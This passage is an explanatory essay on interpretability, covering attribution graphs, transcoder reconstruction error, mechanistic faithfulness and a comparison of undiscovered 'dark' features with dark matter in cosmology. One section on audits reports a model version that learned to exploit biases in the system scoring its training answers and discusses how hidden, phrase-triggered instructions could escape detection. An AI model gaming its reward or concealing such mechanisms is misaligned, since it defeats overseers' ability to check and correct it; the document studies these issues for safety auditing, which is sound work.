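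*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It lets all layers of a transcoder share one budget of 360 active features per token. Compared with a fixed budget for each layer, this raised the completeness score by only 0.008 over 100 prompts, but the replacement score by 0.04.

Scores from different models are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain only 70–80% of the variance, no more than Anthropic's did for Haiku. Either the errors in these models matter less to the output, or the test prompts were easier (one of its example prompts asks for the opposite of "large").

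*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that handle both images and text, using per-layer transcoders, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators. In one of these, FLUX.1[dev], the transcoders left a normalised error of 4–23% on the image side and 0.1–2.9% on the text side.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit that success is difficult to quantify. Even for those prompts, they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

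### What the errors do in a grammar task

A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, examined errors in a task simple enough to check. Google's Gemma 2 2B had to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The team used SAEs and sparse feature circuits, an earlier technique that, unlike Anthropic's graphs, estimates what feeds into each error node.

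They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived when they replaced parts of its activations with average values. On their scale, 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is the performance with everything averaged. Averaging the residual-stream errors on the last word, in all but the final two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. They then restored about 25 of the most important features at layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths, and the score rose to 0.75–0.85. Much of the errors' contribution therefore seems to pass through features that the SAEs capture, but only later in the network.

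The team favours the explanation that the model builds a feature such as "plural subject" over several layers, and that an SAE trained on one layer doesn't detect its unfinished versions. They had hoped that restoring that feature alone would be enough, but it wasn't. They also accept that the errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. If so, rarity probably isn't the reason they were missed, because subject–verb agreement is very common in English.

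A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation. Removing the error may produce an activation unlike those the later layers normally receive, so they could malfunction even if the error carried no information. The commenter proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. One of the researchers replied that inserting the errors from a contrasting sentence made the model favour the other form of the verb, which suggests that the errors contained something specific to that sentence. The commenter agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, though both effects could be at work. The results are preliminary, and the post does not report the proposed test.

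### Attention is a separate gap

A graph with no error nodes could still leave out the crucial step, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not why it attended to that option.

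Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. Before normalisation, the attention that one token pays to another is a score of the form

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations of the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If each activation is a sum of features, a constant and a reconstruction error, multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features, along with terms that involve the errors. In the history question, the terms showed that certain attention heads (the units that carry out attention) favour tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

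Reconstruction error limited this work too. Kamath and colleagues tried three kinds of dictionary and chose SAEs on the residual stream, because in the other two, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. With these SAEs, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied. When the team tried to trace where the "correct answer" features came from, error nodes obscured the inputs coming from other tokens. The team could explain why Haiku attended to option B, but not in any detail how it had recognised 1945 as the right year.

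### No error, but the wrong mechanism

Suppose two properties always occur together in the training text, and an MLP layer responds to only one of them. A transcoder could respond to the other and still reproduce every output perfectly. The graph would then have no error nodes but would show the wrong cause. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for a replacement computing its output in the same way as the model, and they note that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee it.

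The cross-layer design may also hide steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the "Copenhagen" part to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it leaves out the chain of reinforcement if the model does build up its answer that way.

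To test faithfulness, the team changed features and compared the effects with what the graphs predicted. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. The team also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error between them was already about 0.4, and the gap widened over further layers. With larger dictionaries, the directions agreed slightly less well and the sizes of the effects diverged more. Scaling up can therefore shrink the error nodes without making the graph more faithful to the model.

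*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a replacement by its reconstruction error. It compares transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active of the model's own neurons and adds small learned corrections. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two versions of this simpler replacement, but their output probabilities differed substantially more from the original model's than those of any version. Cross-layer transcoders did better than plain neurons on every measure in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those neurons had no learned corrections.

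Even perfect features might not make a model's connections readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* writes out every direct connection between tokens, features and outputs in a one-layer model, again with an error term for the transcoder. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such connections are side effects of forcing many circuits through a small residual stream. Deleting the least effective 70% of all connections barely worsened the model's predictions, but the connections that helped still appeared to outnumber the original model's parameters.

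### What a clean audit would be worth

Attribution graphs can reveal steps that a model's output doesn't show, so an auditor might use them to look for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues think their method could catch such problems with some luck, but would very likely miss the computation that matters. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use), they would treat finding no problems as only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

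A simple calculation shows how modest. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and uses a method that never raises false alarms but misses three real problems in four. After a clean result, the suspicion should fall only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

If the method missed one problem in ten, the suspicion would fall to about 1.1%. Nobody has measured the real miss rate, and the "quarter of prompts" figure can't be used instead, because it counts satisfying explanations of all kinds.

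Lindsey and colleagues met the same ambiguity in a harmless task, writing rhyming poems. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line ending in that word. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.

Olah writes that rare features are less important because they seldom matter. That is reasonable for explaining a model's behaviour on ordinary text, but an auditor may be looking for something that happens once in a million conversations, such as a hidden instruction triggered by a particular phrase. A feature for that phrase would be among the last a dictionary learned, and its absence would barely change the average reconstruction error.

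Dangerous mechanisms are not necessarily rare, though. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of Haiku that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. They knew about this hidden goal before they began and expected the features for the biases to be active only where the biases were relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. Suppressing these features cut the chance that the model would add a self-referential verse to a poem, one of the habits it had learned, from about 48% to 12%.

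## How well does the comparison with cosmology hold?

In a footnote to his note in Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah says he is referring to the original, looser notion of dark matter as matter that people could observe only through its influence. Cosmologists now use the term for something more specific, an unknown kind of particle that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Olah thinks the older notion fits because interpretability is much closer to the cosmology of the early 20th century than to that of the early 21st.

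### What astronomers used to mean

The history of the phrase "dark matter" supports the meaning Olah gives it. According to *A History of Dark Matter* (Bertone and Hooper, 2016), "dark" was once just a description, and dark matter included anything too faint for the telescopes of the day, such as burnt-out stars, cold gas and meteors.

Astronomers inferred dark matter from the motion of visible objects. Lord Kelvin treated the stars of the Milky Way as particles of a gas, whose speeds depend on the total mass pulling on them, and suggested that perhaps a great majority of stars were dark. In 1906, Henri Poincaré noted that Kelvin's method gave about as many stars as telescopes showed, and concluded that there was no dark matter, or at least less of it than of shining matter. Jacobus Kapteyn in 1922 and Jan Oort in 1932 also concluded that there could be only modest amounts.

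Astronomers in the period Olah chose mostly thought dark matter was a minor ingredient. His suggestion that most features may be dark is more like Fritz Zwicky's 1933 report on the Coma cluster of galaxies. Zwicky counted 800 galaxies, assumed each had the mass of a billion suns, and calculated that their speeds should vary by about 80 km/s. The measured figure was about 1,000 km/s. The mass needed to hold a cluster of a given size together grows as the square of the speeds, so Coma needed roughly (1000/80)² ≈ 156 times the mass Zwicky had counted. The distance scale of the time exaggerated such discrepancies (about eightfold in Zwicky's 1937 version), but a large one remains after correction. Zwicky still expected the missing mass to be cold stars, solid bodies and gas.

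Many astronomers doubted the result for decades, and some proposed that clusters were flying apart. In the 1970s, radio observations showed that gas far out in spiral galaxies orbits about as fast as gas further in. The outer gas would orbit more slowly if the visible stars held most of the mass. Later measurements of deuterium left over from the Big Bang and of faint radiation from the early universe showed that less than 20% of all matter is baryonic, meaning made of ordinary atoms.

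### Influence without a law of gravity

A model's answers can be evidence of missing features, much as gravitational effects are evidence of dark matter. Claude's knowledge of coffee shops, for example, is the visible effect of coffee-shop features that the dictionary missed. But astronomers can calculate mass from speed because they know the law that connects them, while no known law gives the number of features behind a correct answer.

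The closest thing to a published criticism of Olah's analogy is Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that recalled facts point to undiscovered features only if directions are a network's only way to store knowledge. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but objects to the stronger claim that they represent everything that way.

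Smith takes his alternative from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program could store the rule for knights and look it up before each move. Something must then apply the rule, and if that also works by looking up rules, the explanation never ends. Some machinery must therefore behave correctly without containing a statement of what it does. A network's knowledge of a street corner might be tacit in this way, held in many small circuits with no feature for the corner. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. His argument includes no estimate of how much of a model's knowledge is tacit.

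Reconstruction error has a more direct influence, since a model's predictions get worse when researchers replace activations with their reconstructions. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) found a threefold difference in another model, OpenLLaMA-3B. But follow-up work to Gurnee's found that the extra damage disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The unusually large effect of SAE errors may therefore only reflect the model's sensitivity to the directions in which its activations normally vary.

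### Nothing in a network is out of reach

Interpretability researchers have direct access to the network they study, while astronomers can only collect the signals that reach them. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed the advantages of studying an artificial network rather than a brain. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They can also read every connection weight, switch neurons off or set them to chosen values, and share the identical network with colleagues. If Claude has a feature for a certain café, that feature contributes to the activations whenever the café comes up, and Anthropic can record those activations in full. But the company lacks a description that separates the café's contribution from everything else.

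Researchers can write more text about a rare subject, whereas astronomers can't make dark matter more common in front of their instruments. A single rare feature is therefore easier to find than Olah's phrase "effectively unobservable" suggests. Someone who suspects that a model has a feature for a particular café can write a thousand sentences about the café and a thousand about its neighbours, then look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets. The direction might reflect only the café's name, so they would next change the activation along it and see whether the model's answers about the café change too.

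However, the method can only find features that someone has already thought to look for, and testing a billion candidates this way would be infeasible. Rarity is a much greater obstacle to cataloguing every feature than to checking for a particular one.

### Too faint, or giving off no light

A larger telescope reveals fainter stars, but no telescope can reveal non-baryonic matter by its light, because it gives off none. Olah's telescope passage treats these two cases as one. In his account, dark features differ from faint ones only in how much computation it takes to find them, because a much more efficient form of dictionary learning could reveal the dark ones too.

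Olah's use of the phrase is consistent with its old meaning in astronomy, under which a star too dim for any existing telescope counted as dark matter. Most readers today know only the modern meaning, and they may take the phrase to imply that no dictionary could ever find the missing features, which Olah's argument doesn't support.

The part of the reconstruction error that hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow is a better candidate for darkness in the modern sense. O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionaries fit this division, since they reduced the linear error and left the nonlinear part. It is hard to establish whether that remainder is a different kind of thing. Astronomers faced a similar question about dim but ordinary objects, such as dead stars and planets, and partly answered it with a method that did not depend on the objects' light. When a compact object passes in front of a distant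 star, its gravity briefly makes the star look brighter. One survey found so few of these events that such objects could make up at most 8% of the mass of the Milky Way's halo, within the range of masses it could detect.

Engels and colleagues had a similar purpose when they tested how well a linear probe could predict the length of each kind of error. But their test relies on assumptions about how features are arranged, whereas the star surveys relied on a well-tested theory of how gravity bends light.

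Unlike a telescope, which doesn't create the stars it shows, a larger dictionary can also add entries that aren't discoveries. Leask and colleagues found that a large dictionary can contain blends that match no single feature of the network, and Smith agrees with OpenAI's Leo Gao that a wide enough one could learn an entry for every data point.

### Measuring the amount

Astronomers measure dark matter by comparing two independently obtained figures. Oort made this kind of comparison in 1932. He used the motions of nearby stars to calculate a total density of 0.092 solar masses per cubic parsec. He then estimated how much of this density stars could account for, extrapolating from the visible ones to those too faint to see. Stars seemed to account for a substantial fraction, and he concluded that gas and meteors contributed less than 0.05 solar masses per cubic parsec.

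Olah's estimate of missing features relies only on extrapolating from the features researchers have found to rarer ones, with no separate total to check it against. Researchers can get such a total only in special cases. Engels and colleagues mention work by Karvonen and colleagues on board games, where the true features are known, so researchers can work out what proportion of them an SAE has learned.

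Reconstruction error can be measured against a total, the variance of the activations. The unexplained share of that variance corresponds roughly to the share of mass that is dark, but the figure depends on whether the total includes the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan set aside. Excluding that direction, their standard SAEs with 64 active entries left 12–33% of the variance unexplained.

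A share of the variance still does not determine the number of features, and in this respect the comparison with cosmology holds better than one might expect. Cosmologists know the total mass of dark matter but not how many particles make it up. One candidate particle, the axion, might weigh 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, and another, the WIMP (weakly interacting massive particle), might weigh 10¹¹ electronvolts. Dark matter made of such axions would contain 10¹⁶ times as many particles as dark matter made of such WIMPs. Olah suggests that rare features are the vast majority by number, so the fact that most of the universe's mass is dark does not support his suggestion, even by analogy.

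### Dark neurons and unlabelled proteins

Neuroscience offers a closer precedent than cosmology. By 2006, neuroscientists were already asking whether the brain had a dark matter problem. They usually study a living brain by placing an electrode near neurons to record their electrical pulses. This method easily misses neurons that fire rarely, or only in response to something very specific, so the recorded sample over-represents neurons that fire often. Dictionary learning has the same bias towards features that are often active.

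Later recordings fit the idea that quiet neurons are common. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, found a small number of highly active neurons and an "overabundance" of ones with low firing rates, which they also called dark matter. Ovsepian (2019), in *The dark matter of the brain*, went further and argued that the great majority of neurons never fire at all. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced. The dispute is about what the cells do, since anatomists can count neurons under a microscope whether or not they fire. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a feature exists, so a coffee-shop feature that no dictionary has found could be rare or could be absent from the network.

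Biologists also use "dark matter" for the roughly half of genes in phages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose function they can't identify. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, LeAnn Lindsey and colleagues took about 600 proteins from such genes and found near-identical matches in wider databases for 94% of them, but only about 10% of these matches supplied a function. Most of the proteins were therefore unexplained but not new to science. Similarly, a high reconstruction error is poor evidence that a network contains an unfamiliar kind of feature, because the sparse dictionary may just be handling a familiar kind badly.

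### A missing planet or a wrong law

In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet. An observer in Berlin found the planet, Neptune, within one degree of the predicted position on the evening he received Le Verrier's letter. Le Verrier later noticed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit and tried to explain it with another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever observed. Einstein eventually explained the anomaly by replacing Newton's law of gravity with general relativity.

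Dark matter has a rival of the same sort. In 1982, Mordehai Milgrom proposed that at accelerations $a$ far below a constant $a_0$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ m/s², the force on a mass $m$ is $ma^2/a_0$ instead of $ma$. For a circular orbit at speed $v$ and distance $r$ from a mass $M$, the acceleration is $v^2/r$, so

$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{m}{a_0}\left(\frac{v^2}{r}\right)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v^4 = GMa_0.$$

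The distance cancels out, so the theory predicts, without any dark matter, the level orbital speeds observed far from a galaxy's centre. It matches the rotation of hundreds of galaxies but fits galaxy clusters poorly. In the Bullet Cluster, a pair of collided clusters, most of the ordinary matter is hot gas, but the bending of light shows that most of the mass is somewhere else. Bertone and Hooper wrote in 2016 that all proposed versions of the theory were difficult to reconcile with such evidence, although research on it continued.

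Olah's argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis, much as the case for dark matter depends on the accepted law of gravity. If activations are not sparse sums of feature directions, searching for the missing directions could be like searching for Vulcan. Olah doesn't compare interpretability with Vulcan or modified gravity, but he takes seriously the possibility that the hypothesis is wrong. Elsewhere in the July 2024 update, he writes that if representations turn out not to be linear in the mathematical sense, "it's back to the drawing board".

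The simplest version of the law has some known exceptions. Engels and colleagues cite circular features in language models, which Olah's broader definition can accommodate, and "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks, which don't lie in any linear subspace. Replying to a comment on his essay, Smith said that trying to fit circular features into the strong hypothesis was like adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to keep their model of the planets working.

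Claflin reads dark matter as a sign that the law is incomplete. He proposes that a network also encodes how features combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". To test this, he trained an SAE together with a second component that adds linear and pairwise combinations of its features. This cut the reconstruction error by 41%. But the linear combinations alone reduced the distortion of the model's output by 50.9%, and including the pairwise ones increased that reduction only to 51.9%. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations as ordinary features. The experiment is better evidence that the SAE was missing something than that the missing part is nonlinear.

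The fault may also lie in how an SAE chooses its active entries. A standard encoder scores them all in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. In image models, this method found features that standard encoders missed, while still reconstructing activations as a sum of dictionary directions.

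The size of the error doesn't show which of these explanations is right, since even the tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit required a new theory. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals of 0.28 for a small Gemma model with 32 active entries and 0.20 with 128, and treats residuals like these as small enough to justify assuming sparsity. Others think residuals of similar size need explaining.

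In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq questions a different assumption, that the features a model uses must form a dictionary for its activations. If this assumption is wrong, a complete list of the model's features could still fail to reconstruct the activations exactly, and a dictionary that reconstructs them without error might not consist of the model's features.

Smith suggests a possible test of the strong hypothesis. If it were true, a sufficiently large and well-tuned SAE should settle on one true set of features, perhaps with a visible change in its scaling curve when it did. He knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. Both explanations could also be partly right. Milgrom's theory reduces the unseen mass that galaxy clusters need but does not eliminate it. Similarly, a network whose activations are only partly sparse sums could still have a great many rare features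 that dictionaries miss.
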